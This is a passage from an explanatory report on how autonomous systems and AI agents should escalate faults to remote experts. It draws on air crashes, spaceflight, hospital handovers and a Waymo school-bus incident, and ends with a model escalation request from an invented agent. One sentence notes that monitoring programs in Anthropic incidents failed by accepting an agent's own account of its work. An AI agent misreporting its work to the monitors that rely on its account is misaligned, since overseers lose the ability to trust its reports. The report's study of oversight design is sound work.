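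| Diversion | Starts | Reaches the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' calculation | 1:14 | 1:26:17 |
| Simulator, from the first smell | 1:10:38 | About 1:26:40 |
| Simulator, steep descent without wind | 1:15:36 | 1:25:51 |
| Simulator, steep descent with a tailwind | 1:15:36 | 1:25:23 |
| Simulator, two gentler descents | 1:15:36 | 1:24:55 |

The autopilot failed at 1:24:09, and the flight recorders lost power at 1:25:41. Even Bombardi's quickest runs would have ended 46 seconds after systems began to fail, when the fire was already affecting the cockpit. The run from the first smell would have ended about a minute after the recorders stopped. Bombardi compared his times mainly with the moment of impact, though he acknowledged that the aircraft may have been unflyable in its last minutes. The investigators' conclusion is more convincing, but the margin is small.

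Heading straight for the nearest runway is still a better response to unexplained smoke than finishing the checklists first. The pilots can keep investigating during the descent, and if the smoke turns out to be harmless, the airline loses some time and money. Bombardi thought this crew had done nothing wrong, given what they knew, and argued for fire sensors in hidden areas, which would have detected what neither the crew nor the controller could see.

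### Alaska 261: troubleshooting while the damage grew

On 31 January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-83 left Puerto Vallarta in Mexico for San Francisco and Seattle. During the climb, its horizontal stabiliser jammed. This is the small wing at the tail that keeps the nose level, and a motor adjusts it by turning a long screw through a nut. The threads of the nut had worn so badly that they were shearing off. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2003) gives most of these times:

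- 13:50: The stabiliser makes its last normal movement.
- 15:21: A series of radio transmissions begins, probably between the crew and the airline's maintenance staff.
- 15:52: A dispatcher warns that landing in Los Angeles instead of San Francisco could mean a delay of 60 to 90 minutes.
- 16:09: The captain runs the motor again. The jam gives way and the aircraft dives, but the pilots recover.
- 16:18: The captain extends the flaps and finds the aircraft "pretty stable", then retracts them.
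- 16:19: The first officer argues for simply landing while they still have control, and the captain agrees.
- 16:21: After a second dive, the aircraft crashes into the Pacific, killing all 88 people on board.

The crew's first decision, to keep flying, was reasonable. The aircraft was controllable, no checklist called for a landing, and they would have needed about 45 minutes to burn enough fuel to reach the maximum landing weight. But the flight stayed manageable for more than two hours, which made the fault look stable. The crew then used the autopilot, contrary to the checklist, and this hid how far out of balance the aircraft was.

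The people on the ground could not identify the cause either. Maintenance staff told the pilots they had found no history of trouble with the aircraft in the past 30 days. Their search did not go back far enough to find a clue in the airline's records. More than two years earlier, a mechanic had measured the wear in this mechanism at the permitted limit, but the mechanism passed when it was measured again.

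The US Federal Aviation Administration's summary *McDonnell Douglas MD-83* describes the pilots working the trim switches and handles while in contact with dispatch and maintenance. The electrical meter jumped when they tried the motor, and they should have realized from this that the motor worked but the jam was too strong for it. They could learn little from further attempts and might break something. The NTSB found that the pilots' attempts went well beyond the checklist and eventually freed the jam, although it could not determine how much they contributed to the accident.

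The board recommended that if an aircraft has a control fault but can still be controlled, its pilots should complete the checklist, try nothing else and land at the nearest suitable airport. Boeing had advised crews only to "consider" landing, which the board thought too weak. The board also found that the dispatchers appeared to have tried to influence the crew to continue to San Francisco. A remote organisation can have its own reasons for wanting a system to keep operating, and it can try to influence the crew while giving them technical advice.

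### Kegworth: a quick decision about the wrong engine

On 8 January 1989 a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737 flying from London to Belfast. The aircraft shook, and smoke entered the cockpit. Within about half a minute, the pilots had throttled back the right engine, which was working normally. They shut it down just over two minutes after the shaking began.

The mistake was hard to notice because the shaking stopped. The pilots had switched off the automatic throttle so they could throttle back the right engine. The automatic throttle had been feeding more fuel to the damaged left engine, which ran more smoothly with less. The pilots expected the shaking to stop if they throttled back the damaged engine, so checking only whether the step had worked would have confirmed their wrong diagnosis. The left engine's vibration gauge still showed the maximum, but pilots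 had learned to distrust such gauges on older aircraft.

The crew diverted to East Midlands Airport. On the way, the captain began to review what they had seen, but a radio call interrupted him. Passengers had heard him announce a problem with the right engine. Some passengers and cabin crew had seen flames or sparks from the left one, but nobody told the pilots. Less than a minute before landing, the left engine lost power, and the aircraft crashed beside the M1 motorway near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

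The damaged engine ran for about 18 more minutes, so the pilots could have taken a minute to compare the gauges or ask the cabin crew what they could see. British investigators concluded that the pilots reacted too early and contrary to their training. Asking remote engineers might also have helped, if only because someone would have had to read out the figures for both engines.

### Apollo 13 and the station's cooling loop

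On Apollo 13, the shortened start-up of the lunar module had to fit into an estimated 18 minutes of remaining power, so any advice had to save more time than it took to deliver. When the controller offered a new procedure, one astronaut first asked how long it was, and the controller answered that it was "just four lines". The transcript in Parisi and colleagues shows that it could be this short because the crew already had the full procedure, and the controller only had to say which numbered steps to do and which to omit.

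Mission control also estimated how much time was left. The crew shut down the main craft within three hours of the explosion, with the lunar module working and the navigation data saved. At Mars, where a radio signal's round trip takes up to about 40 minutes, the power would have run out before the first reply arrived.

The cooling failure on the International Space Station began on 11 December 2013, when the pump in one of the two cooling loops shut down because its ammonia had become too cold. About half the station's equipment was at risk of overheating, and a failure in the other loop would have ended all cooling. But if the pump was restarted, the cold ammonia could freeze the water in a heat exchanger, which might burst and let ammonia into the cabin.

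Ground experts worked out that a valve was at fault, kept essential equipment running and planned the spacewalks that replaced the pump module. They also nearly caused a disaster. Brian Derkowski, who led NASA's investigation, explains in Defense Media Network's *A Narrative Around the Details* that some of the controllers' planned actions stopped the water flow through one heat exchanger and nearly froze it. The plans relied on a mistaken assumption from the station's design that the right configuration would prevent freezing. The investigation led NASA to update procedures and parts of the automatic recovery software. The controllers had a fast link and plenty of data, but these did not correct the error in their plans.

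For the version of this failure that they imagined on the way to Mars, Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, in *Extreme Problem Solving II*, identify three points in the first two hours where a mistake could lose the ship or its crew:

1. The crew has to notice which equipment is getting too hot before Earth can warn them.
2. They have to realise that the valve is jammed, even though the computer has commanded it to stop cooling the loop. If they trust the command, they will think the loop is safe while it carries dangerously cold ammonia.
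3. They have to restart the pump soon enough to prevent overheating without letting the heat exchanger freeze.

In the researchers' timeline, which they call optimistic, the crew gets all three decisions right. The researchers worked it out on paper and did not test it with astronauts, so it shows which decisions a crew would face but not how often a crew would get them right. A real crew would probably carry written procedures from Earth, which could contain an error like the one in 2013.

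Sometimes a team has plenty of time to investigate a fault but doesn't use it. After a spacewalk on 9 July 2013, astronauts found a little water in Luca Parmitano's helmet. They blamed a leaking drink bag, and mission control agreed. A week later, 44 minutes into another spacewalk, his helmet began to fill with water. It covered his nose and eyes, and he found his way back to the airlock largely from memory. Afterwards, his crewmates found about 1.5 litres in the helmet. NASA's investigators concluded that if someone had challenged the drink bag explanation, controllers would probably have investigated further before the second spacewalk.

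### A blood clot in orbit

The longest wait among these cases turned out well. An astronaut was about two months into a six-month stay on the station when an ultrasound scan for a research study showed a suspected clot in a neck vein. The astronaut had no symptoms. Doctors on Earth guided a second scan in real time, and two radiologists confirmed the clot. NASA consulted Stephan Moll, a clotting specialist at the University of North Carolina.

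If the clot was left untreated, a piece could break off and block an artery in the lungs. But drugs that prevent clotting make any bleeding worse, and the station had no drug to reverse their effect. The doctors chose daily injections of enoxaparin, of which the station had 20 vials. After 33 days they reduced the dose to make the supply last. A cargo ship brought apixaban tablets 42 days after the diagnosis, and the astronaut took those until four days before returning to Earth. The clot disappeared within days of landing, without further treatment.

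The doctors had time to discuss the case, repeat the scans and change the treatment. A delay of 20 minutes each way would have affected only the guided scans. Supplies would have been a bigger problem on a Mars mission, because a crew can't use a remedy it doesn't have, even if an expert recommends the right one. At the initial dosage, 20 vials would last a 70-kilogram person about eight weeks, but the treatment took roughly three months.

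### Why spacecraft carry on through critical manoeuvres

During most of a flight, a spacecraft that detects a serious fault can enter safe mode and wait for instructions. It should not do this while braking into orbit around a planet, because if the engine stops too early, the craft flies past and may not have enough fuel to come back.

When NASA's Cassini probe reached Saturn in 2004, its engine had to burn for about 96 minutes. A radio signal took 84 minutes to reach Earth, so only 12 minutes of the burn remained when controllers learned it had begun. If Cassini had stopped and asked for help at the start, the earliest possible answer would have arrived after 168 minutes, more than an hour after the burn should have ended.

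Engineers therefore change the fault protection for such manoeuvres, usually in these ways:

- They disable responses that would stop the manoeuvre for a minor fault, such as a failed instrument.
- They have the software switch to backup equipment and continue. Cassini carried a second main engine for this purpose.
- They mark points in the command sequence from which a computer can resume after a restart.
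- They end the burn when the craft has slowed by the right amount instead of at a fixed time, so that the engine can make up for an interruption.

The experts decide beforehand which faults the craft should ignore, and they test the sequence in simulators. Once the burn ends, the craft can return to its usual rule of stopping and contacting Earth.

Carrying on can also be wrong. In December 2010 Japan's Akatsuki probe began a 12-minute burn to enter orbit around Venus. After about two and a half minutes it lost its proper orientation, its software stopped the engine, and the probe missed Venus. Engineers later concluded that a blocked valve had reduced the fuel supply, which probably broke the engine, so continuing would probably not have worked. Stopping left the small thrusters usable, and in 2015 they put Akatsuki into orbit around Venus. Designers therefore need to distinguish faults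 that only threaten the manoeuvre from those that could destroy the craft.

Software agents also have critical manoeuvres, since stopping partway can leave their work half done. Designers should decide before an agent starts which faults justify stopping and which steps it must finish before stopping.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the seven main cases.

| Case | Time to harm | Could the crew undo the key action? | What the distant expert knew that the crew did not |
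|---|---|---|---|
| United 232 | 44 minutes to the crash | No, once they were landing | Nothing that helped |
| Swissair 111 | 13½ minutes to the first failures | Yes, they could cancel a diversion | That Halifax was much closer than Boston |
| Alaska 261 | 2 hours 19 minutes to the first dive | No, once the jam gave way | Nothing that helped |
| Kegworth | Nearly 20 minutes to the crash | Possibly, by restarting the engine in time | The crew did not ask |
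| Apollo 13 | About 18 minutes by the ground's estimate | No, they could not recover used power | Which steps to omit |
| Cooling loop | Perhaps an hour to restart the pump | Mostly, but not if the heat exchanger burst | How the loop worked and the valve's history |
| Blood clot | Unknown | Partly, by stopping the drug | How to read the scans and treat the clot |

Expert help worked in 18 minutes on Apollo 13 and failed in more than two hours on Alaska 261, so the amount of time does not explain the outcomes. The Apollo controllers knew something the crew needed and could explain it in a few sentences. On Alaska 261, neither the crew nor the experts knew the cause of the problem, and they did not find it by talking longer.

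A system should therefore find out early whether the expert knows anything useful. United's crew learned in their first conversation that maintenance had no new ideas. Such an answer is useful if the system then stops waiting, and the expert can work on something else, such as finding a longer runway. United's flight operations department did consider the runway, but its question reached the dispatcher's radio only six minutes before the landing.

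Reversibility matters most for the actions a system tries while it waits. Station controllers could move the faulty valve through its range to learn about it, because they could command it again afterwards. Alaska's pilots also tested their equipment, but one test released a jam that had been holding the tail in place. Before a test, a system should consider the worst possible result as well as what it might learn.

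The crews of Swissair 111 and Alaska 261 had no good estimate of how long they had before harm occurred, and they were reassured when no new symptoms appeared. On Swissair 111, smoke had probably stopped entering the cockpit for a while because air was carrying it elsewhere. A quiet period is good evidence of safety only if the system has sensors where the damage would appear. Otherwise, the system should plan for the shorter end of the plausible range of times before harm occurs.

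### Hindsight and famous cases

Knowing how these cases ended makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. The Alaska pilots did not know that the threads were failing. If the jam had held, their persistence might have looked like good airmanship, and a crew that instead made an overweight landing in Puerto Vallarta might have had to explain why. Judging a decision by what the crew could have known at the time is fairer, and the NTSB did so when it called the Alaska pilots' choice to continue understandable.

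The records also have gaps. In all three American and Canadian cases, the cockpit voice recorder held only about the last half hour of recorded sound. The Alaska 261 recording therefore lacks the pilots' early troubleshooting and the start of their talks with maintenance. On the Swissair flight, the recorders stopped nearly six minutes before impact. Nobody can be sure what the crews saw or tried during those periods.

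Selection bias is a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 crews troubleshoot a jammed control with their airline, and 999 land safely while one crashes. The crash gets a long official report, but the other flights may get only a line in a maintenance log. Suppose another 1,000 crews try to land immediately, and two crash because they hurried. Someone who read only about the first crash would conclude that troubleshooting is more dangerous, although its crash rate in this example is half that of landing immediately.

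The successes people hear about are a selective sample too. They remember Apollo 13 because the improvised remedy worked under great pressure, but they rarely hear about advice that made no difference. Seven famous cases can therefore show how waiting succeeds or fails, but not how often. To measure how often, researchers need records of every serious fault over a period, including the dull ones, as in the counts from the space station's database. Operators of AI agents could collect such data more easily than airlines can, by logging each request for help, what the agent did while it waited and whether the answer changed anything.

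## Getting the problem to the expert without losing information

A remote expert works from a description of the fault, and the description may be wrong or incomplete. The people and programs that pass it on shorten it, replace readings with opinions and drop details that seem unimportant. This is especially risky with a new kind of fault, because nobody knows yet which details matter.

### One voice from mission control

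NASA's mission control has many experts but only a narrow channel to the crew. According to Parisi and colleagues, 15 to 20 specialists in the front room monitor the vehicle's data, send it commands and coordinate with the crew. Others support them from back rooms and a separate Mission Evaluation Room. During the day, more than 80 people are ready to respond to a fault.

Almost none of the specialists in mission control speak to the crew. The CapCom, short for "capsule communicator" and traditionally an astronaut, does that. A specialist who wants to tell the crew something first raises it with the flight director, who runs the room. If the flight director agrees, the CapCom words the message and passes it on. The space station has some exceptions. For example, doctors talk to astronauts privately, and a separate communicator in Alabama handles experiments.

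Having only one person speak to the crew protects the crew's attention. If 20 specialists each spoke to the crew for two minutes an hour, the crew would spend 40 minutes listening. Some of the instructions would also conflict, since the power specialist might want to switch off a pump that the cooling specialist wants to keep running. When only one person speaks to the crew, the flight director has to settle such disputes before the crew hears anything. A CapCom who has trained in the same cockpit also knows what the crew can see and reach, and when they are too busy to listen.

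The crew usually hears only the specialists' decision, and may not learn how sure they were, who disagreed or what the second choice was. Each relay can also garble the message. When lightning struck Apollo 12, the controller who recognised the jumbled readings told the flight director to have the crew set the switch labelled SCE to "auxiliary". The flight director did not know the switch and asked him to repeat the instruction. The CapCom radioed it to the commander, who did not know it either and repeated it as "FCE". The CapCom corrected him, and another astronaut, Alan Bean, knew where to find the switch. The flight director and the commander each repeated what they thought they had heard, so the instruction got through even though neither understood it.

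Only one controller speaks to the crew, but all the controllers can hear what the crew says and see the vehicle's readings on their screens, so nobody has to describe the problem to them second-hand. Engineers who help an AI agent could copy this arrangement. One of them should send the instructions, so that the agent never receives conflicting ones, but all of them should be able to read its logs directly.

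### What hospital handovers lose

Hospital doctors describe their patients to the next shift every day, and researchers have measured how much information gets lost. In *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (2007), Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues observed British junior doctors passing information about 12 simulated patients from one doctor to the next, five times in a row. The doctors either only talked, talked while the listener took notes, or handed over a printed sheet with all the information.

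| Method | Information left after five handovers | Share kept at each handover |
|---|---|---|
| Speech only | 2.5% | 48% |
| Speech with notes | 85.5% | 97% |
| Printed sheet | 99% | 99.8% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes each handover keeps the same share *r* of the content, so five handovers keep *r*^5. A spoken report that kept 48 percent of its content at each handover would lose more than three quarters of it in two handovers.

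Bhabra and colleagues concede that the set-up was artificial. On a real ward, doctors can check the patient or the records when their memory fails, so a purely spoken handover probably loses less information there. They also note that a printed sheet works only if someone keeps it up to date. The sheet will also carry a wrong diagnosis to the fifth doctor as reliably as a correct one.

Written forms have also helped on real wards. *Standardised proformas improve patient handover*, an audit of trauma patient handovers, found that a structured form raised the share of data passed on from 73 to 93 percent. The researchers counted only what doctors wrote down, so part of the increase may be information they had previously passed on aloud.

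Passing on more information does not ensure that the expert gets what is essential. In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, experts judged more than 60 percent of what doctors passed on to be unnecessary, while almost half of the essential information was missing. Some of this may reflect disagreement among experts about what is essential, and they would presumably disagree more about a novel anomaly.

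*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) provides the best evidence that better handovers prevent harm. The study covered 10,740 admissions at nine children's units in the United States and Canada. The hospitals adopted a format called I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness (including plans for what might go wrong) and synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

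| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm from treatment | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Errors in diagnosis | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Errors with medication | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Unpreventable harm from treatment | 3.0 | 2.8 |

The last two changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The handovers took hardly any longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

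The study compared each hospital with itself before the change, so something else could have caused the improvement. The researchers reduced this risk by starting at different times in different hospitals and comparing the same months of the year. Unpreventable harm stayed about the same, which suggests that the patients had not become easier to treat. The nurses who collected the data knew which period they were in. The two doctors who classified each incident did not, but they agreed only about 70 percent of the time.

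Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors did not fall significantly at three of them. The hospitals introduced training and a publicity campaign along with the format, so nobody can tell how much the format contributed. An operator should therefore not expect the same reduction in errors from only giving an AI agent a good form to fill in.

The last part of I-PASS, in which the receiver repeats the main points, seems to be the one people most often skip. In the secondary analysis, only one participant summarised what they had heard, and only for one patient. *Critcomms*, a survey of Scottish ambulance staff, found that 41 percent often or always got an immediate acknowledgement when they handed over a patient, and 84 percent had to repeat information at least sometimes. The most common acknowledgement was "thank you", which does not show whether the listener understood.

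A fixed format can also help the listener remember. *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover* reports a trial of handovers from rescue services to a children's emergency department. Once the rescue crews used a fixed format, doctors remembered 16 percent more key facts 15 minutes after the handover, and nurses about 10 percent more.

### When a language model passes on the message

When an AI agent asks for help, it usually sends a summary it wrote itself. Sometimes the summary passes through several models, as when an agent reports to a supervising agent, which then reports to an engineer.

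Language models tend to drop the words that limit a claim. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models broadened the findings in 26 to 73 percent of cases, and most models did so even when the prompt asked for accuracy. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all ten are now out of date.

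In a fault report, the same habit could turn "the valve did not respond to two commands" into "the valve is stuck". The second version is shorter and sounds more useful, but it leaves out the possibility that the commands never arrived. An engineer who reads it will probably start with the valve and may not check the link.

Errors can also build up along a chain of agents. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed and colleagues had language models repeatedly translate texts into other languages and back. Distortion accumulated at a rate that depended on the languages and the complexity of the chain, and more restrictive prompts reduced the distortion. Translating a text differs from reporting a fault, so the experiment supports the general worry but doesn't show how much information a chain of agents would lose.

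Much as in the hospital experiment, ordinary software should copy the original readings and logs and attach them to the message, so that every model in the chain passes on the same file. The models can still write summaries, and the engineer can check any sentence against the data. If a supervising agent rewrites the request, it should also forward the first agent's version.

An engineer with many requests will often read just the summary and not open the attachments, so each important claim in the summary should point to the relevant line in the log. A second model could check the summary against the log before the request goes out. It should see the log first, because the monitoring programs in the Anthropic incidents went wrong by accepting the agent's own account.

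### Describing a sick passenger to a doctor on the ground

When a passenger falls ill on an airliner, cabin crew with little medical training may have to describe the patient to a doctor thousands of miles away. *In-Flight Medical Events on Commercial Airline Flights* (Alves, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) analysed 77,790 such events, which 84 airlines reported to one medical support centre in 2022 and 2023. These events occurred about once every 212 flights, and the aircraft diverted in 1.7 percent of cases.

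Duke Health's *New Study Reveals the Frequency of In-Flight Medical Emergencies* reports that about 8 percent of the passengers went to hospital after landing and that 293 cases involved cardiac arrest. Survival after cardiac arrest was far lower than on the ground. The study had no comparison group of flights without doctors' advice, so these figures do not show how much the advice helped.

The request can pass through several people before a doctor hears it. eGlobal Travel Media's *Sick at 30000 feet* describes how a flight attendant at Delta Air Lines tells the captain, who radios the airline's dispatcher. The dispatcher contacts a coordinator at a medical service called STAT-MD, who takes down the flight details and then brings in a doctor. If the captain makes the call from the cockpit, neither the captain nor the doctor can see the patient. In UPMC's *In the Air Emergency Care*, a STAT-MD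 doctor says the main difficulty of the work is making recommendations without examining the patient.

Airlines partly make up for the crew's lack of medical training with forms. SKYbrary's *Medical Emergencies* explains that flight attendants use the medical service's checklists to record the passenger's age, medical history, medication, pulse, blood pressure and symptoms, which the pilots read out to the doctor. A flight attendant can measure a pulse without knowing why it matters. Without the form, the doctor might hear only that the passenger "looks awful", which could describe either a faint or a heart attack.

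The doctor can also replace a medical question with one that anybody can answer. A flight attendant can't be expected to recognize a stroke, but can ask the passenger to smile, raise both arms and repeat a sentence, then report whether one side of the face droops, one arm sinks or the words are slurred. A good description matters because a suspected stroke raised the odds of diversion about twentyfold in the study.

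MedAire's *What The Largest Aviation Medical Database Reveals About Sick Passengers* says that 25 airlines use its app, which takes the crew through data collection step by step. MedAire ran the support centre in the study and sells the app, so its praise for the app is weak evidence. The principle is the same as for the paper forms, but software can also choose the next question based on the last answer.

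Doctors, nurses or other medical volunteers on board helped in about a third of the events. The review *In-Flight Medical Emergencies* (2018) advises volunteers to state their background, examine the passenger and report their findings to the ground through the flight crew. The doctor on the ground then guides the treatment, so the volunteer acts mainly as a better-trained observer.

Even a trained observer can affect the decision in ways that have little to do with the findings. When a doctor volunteered, the odds of diversion were nearly eight times as high, even after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Duke Health suggests that crews call for volunteers in the more serious cases. Paulo Alves, the study's first author, says on MedAire's website that a volunteer working alone is in an uncomfortable position, and that a diversion is the safest course for them personally. Both explanations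 are probably true, since the adjustment cannot account for everything that made a crew ask for a doctor. The ground doctor should therefore ask for the volunteer's findings before their recommendation, so that fear of blame does not affect how they describe the patient.

The airline also affects whether the expert hears about a problem at all. Airlines reported between 7 and 257 events per million passengers. Justin Devlin, another co-author of the study, attributes most of this variation to the airlines' rules about when to call, rather than to how many of their passengers are ill. Operators will have the same difficulty when they compare how often different AI agents ask for help, because a low number may mean that an agent meets few faults or that it rarely reports them.

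### Keeping track of a delayed conversation

A delayed link makes it easy to match an answer to the wrong question. Suppose a crew is five light-minutes from Earth. At 10:00 they ask, "Shall we open valve A?" At 10:06 they add, "Should we close valve B first?" At 10:10 they hear "yes" from Earth. The people on Earth cannot have heard the second question yet, but a busy crew might take the reply as an answer to it and close valve B.

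Ute Fischer and Kathleen Mosier, psychologists who have studied this problem with NASA, developed protocols to prevent such mistakes. In research with Judith Orasanu in 2013, they had found that delay puts speakers out of step, so that messages overlap or arrive in the wrong order. Karasinski and colleagues summarise the later work, which suggests that people cope better when a protocol helps them follow each thread of a conversation and the order of its messages. Four habits serve this purpose:

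- Start each message with its topic, so that the listener knows which thread it belongs to.
- Give the time of sending and, if the message describes a changing situation, the time of the data.
- Repeat enough of the question for the answer to make sense by itself. "Yes, open valve A" would have prevented the mistake in the example.
- Read back any instruction that could do damage if someone misheard it.

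Fischer and Mosier tested their protocols during simulated missions in HERA and in NEEMO, an undersea habitat off Florida. Crew members who had trained with the protocols rated their communication with mission control about equally effective on days with and without a delay. Untrained crew members gave considerably lower ratings on days with a delay. Mission controllers also complained that crew members did tasks incorrectly, followed procedures poorly and needed time-consuming extra help.

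These results are mainly ratings and comments. People who have learned a method may rate it well because they expect it to work, and good ratings do not show that fewer messages went wrong. The protocols also would not have solved the problem of finding the right recipient, which caused four out of five messages to fail in one delayed HERA experiment.

When the one-way delay is 22 minutes, as it can be near Mars, reading back an instruction and waiting for confirmation adds 44 minutes. The crew could wait for confirmation only on steps they cannot undo. For other steps, they could send the read-back and begin at once, and Earth would correct them if necessary. On a fast link, read-back takes seconds, so there is little reason to skip it.

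Crews and controllers also tend to move from speech to text as the delay grows. Text takes more care to write, but people can reread it. In interviews by Karasinski and colleagues, people said that messages became longer and less frequent. A long message can save whole exchanges by answering follow-up questions in advance, but it gives the receiver more to sort through.

### A model request from an AI agent

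The invented example below returns to the agent that was moving 10,000 customer records to a new database when the totals stopped matching. At 02:55, the agent writes to an on-call engineer.

> Subject: Customer migration, balances differ. Wrong bills go out at 06:00 unless someone acts. Sent 02:55, data from 02:50.
>
> Observed: The agent has copied 4,000 of 10,000 records. The totals matched after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 records. At 02:40, after 4,000, the customers' stored credit was £218.60 lower in the new database than in the old one. The balances differ for 23 customers, all copied after 02:30.
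>
> Attached: Both databases' entries for the 23 customers, the agent's action log and the refund program's log, all exported by the backup software. The new database's write log is not included because the agent has no permission to read it.
>
> Tried: At 02:44 the agent read both databases again and found the same difference. At 02:48 it copied one of the 23 records to a separate test database, and the balance there was correct. It has stopped making changes, saved both databases and released its locks.
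>
> Possible explanations: (1) The refund program, which started at 02:30, updated only the old database. This fits the 19 customers who received refunds but not the 4 who didn't. (2) Another program is changing balances in the new database. This could explain all 23, but the agent cannot test it. (3) The cause is something else.
>
> Time to harm: At 06:00 the billing program will use the new balances and overcharge these customers. If explanation 2 is right, more balances may change before then.
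>
> Question: What else can write to the balances in the new database, and what did it write between 02:30 and 02:40? If that does not explain the 4 customers without refunds, what should the agent check next?
>
> Fallback: If no answer arrives by 05:30, the agent will postpone billing for the 4,000 copied customers by 24 hours, which the migration plan permits. This takes about 5 minutes, and staff can reverse it.

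The subject line gives the urgency first, as I-PASS does, because the engineer may have several requests waiting. It also gives the age of the data, so an engineer who reads the message at 04:00 knows the figures may have changed.

"Observed" contains readings but no theory. If the agent had written that the refund program broke the migration, the engineer would have started from an explanation that fits only 19 of the 23 customers. "Observed" also includes the totals that did match, because they narrow down when the trouble began. A shorter summary would probably have left them out as uninteresting.

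The attachments let the engineer check the agent's account. The backup software exports them because a model can change figures when it retypes them. The request also lists the missing log, since the engineer might otherwise assume that the agent had read it and found nothing wrong.

The list of what the agent has tried, with the results, saves the engineer from asking for the same tests, which would waste an exchange each time on a slow link. The test at 02:48 fits both explanations, because a fresh copy would be correct under either, but the engineer can see this only if the agent says exactly what it did. The engineer also needs to know what the agent has changed, in case that altered the evidence.

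Each explanation includes the evidence against it, which tends to get lost when a message is relayed several times. The four customers without refunds are the best clue that the obvious explanation is incomplete. But because they are a small part of the data, a summary might say that "most" of the customers had received refunds. The third explanation, "something else", reminds the engineer that the agent's list may not contain the right answer.

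The engineer uses the time to harm to judge how long they can investigate. Without it, they might treat the request as an emergency and guess, or leave it until morning. The 06:00 deadline is firm but the risk of further changes is uncertain, so the agent states them separately.

The question starts with a request for a fact that the engineer can find and the agent cannot. "May the agent continue?" would be quicker to answer, but a yes would not explain the four customers. A yes-or-no question can also get a quick wrong answer, as happened when a Waymo car sent one about a school bus.

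Finally, the fallback means that both the agent and the engineer know what will happen if the engineer doesn't reply. The agent will not resume the migration by itself, but it will postpone billing so that the wrong bills don't go out. Postponing takes five minutes and the deadline leaves 30, so the agent has time to try again if the first attempt fails. An engineer who knows a reason not to postpone billing can say so before 05:30.

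Before the agent does anything it cannot undo, it should state how it understood the expert's reply and what it expects each step to do. If the expert writes "restore the balances", for example, the agent should say which balances, from which database and as of what time.

The whole request takes about two minutes to read. An engineer in a hurry can start with the subject, the question and the fallback, and read the rest as needed. The individual parts have support from medicine and spaceflight, but the combination is untested. Operators could test it by recording how often engineers have to ask for something the request should have contained, and which parts they never use.

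*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes making structured requests like this compulsory. Software outside the agent would suspend the agent's work, send the request to a list of people in order, and apply a preset response if nobody answers. The proposal is one individual's draft, not a standard. It expires on 30 December 2026 and, according to its own notice, should be cited only as work in progress. Of the six replies it allows, three are forms of approval, and the others redirect, defer or end the work. These suit an agent that needs permission, but an engineer who first wants the result of another test would have to fit that request into one of the six.

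## Checking the expert's advice before acting on it

An autonomous system can notice a problem, stop safely, ask about it and still get a wrong answer. This happened to a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026.

### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended two stop arms, which are signs that swing out from the driver's side. The road is undivided, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

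NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop as it approached a school bus from the opposite direction. Three cars passed the bus in the other westbound lane. The Waymo car sent the company's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed in the lane to its right, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no crash.

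This account is preliminary and does not name a cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Waymo had already recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles for passing school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), those cars slowed or stopped, then moved off because the software wrongly determined that they were in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. The January case looks different, because the car drove on only after receiving an answer to its query.

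The correction did not end the incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the road safety regulator, NHTSA, is now examining 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the violations came after the correction. The NTSB is also investigating a case from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026) notes that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but it may partly reflect that schools close for much of the summer and that a citation requires a camera or a witness.

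### The question, the answer and the car's own evidence

The table separates what the NTSB has established from possible explanations that nobody has confirmed.

| | Established | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The question | It combined two questions: whether this was a school bus, and whether its signals were active | The agent may have meant "No" to only one of them |
| The answer | It was wrong | A passing car may have hidden the stop arms, or an image may have caught the lights between flashes |
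| The car's evidence | The car stopped before it asked, and moved while the stop arms were out | The software may have treated the other drivers' behaviour as a sign that it could go |

The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the robotaxi's question. The NTSB's page gives the order of events but no reason for the question.

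The question also left out what the car would do with the answer. An agent who knew that "No" would send the car past a bus full of children might have looked longer. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it measures its agents by how often they are correct and how quickly they handle a request, so they have some reason to hurry. A safer question would be "Are any red lights flashing or stop arms out?", with "can't tell" as a possible answer and a warning that the car will drive on if the agent chooses "no".

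The car's software could also have given more weight to its own evidence. Suppose it put the probability that the signals were active at 90 percent, and agents get such questions wrong 5 percent of the time. After an agent answers "No", there is still a 32 percent chance that the signals are active. Passing could have killed a child, while waiting a little longer would have delayed an empty car. Nobody outside Waymo knows what probability the software assigned, or whether it makes any such comparison.

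### Whether cars can reject bad advice

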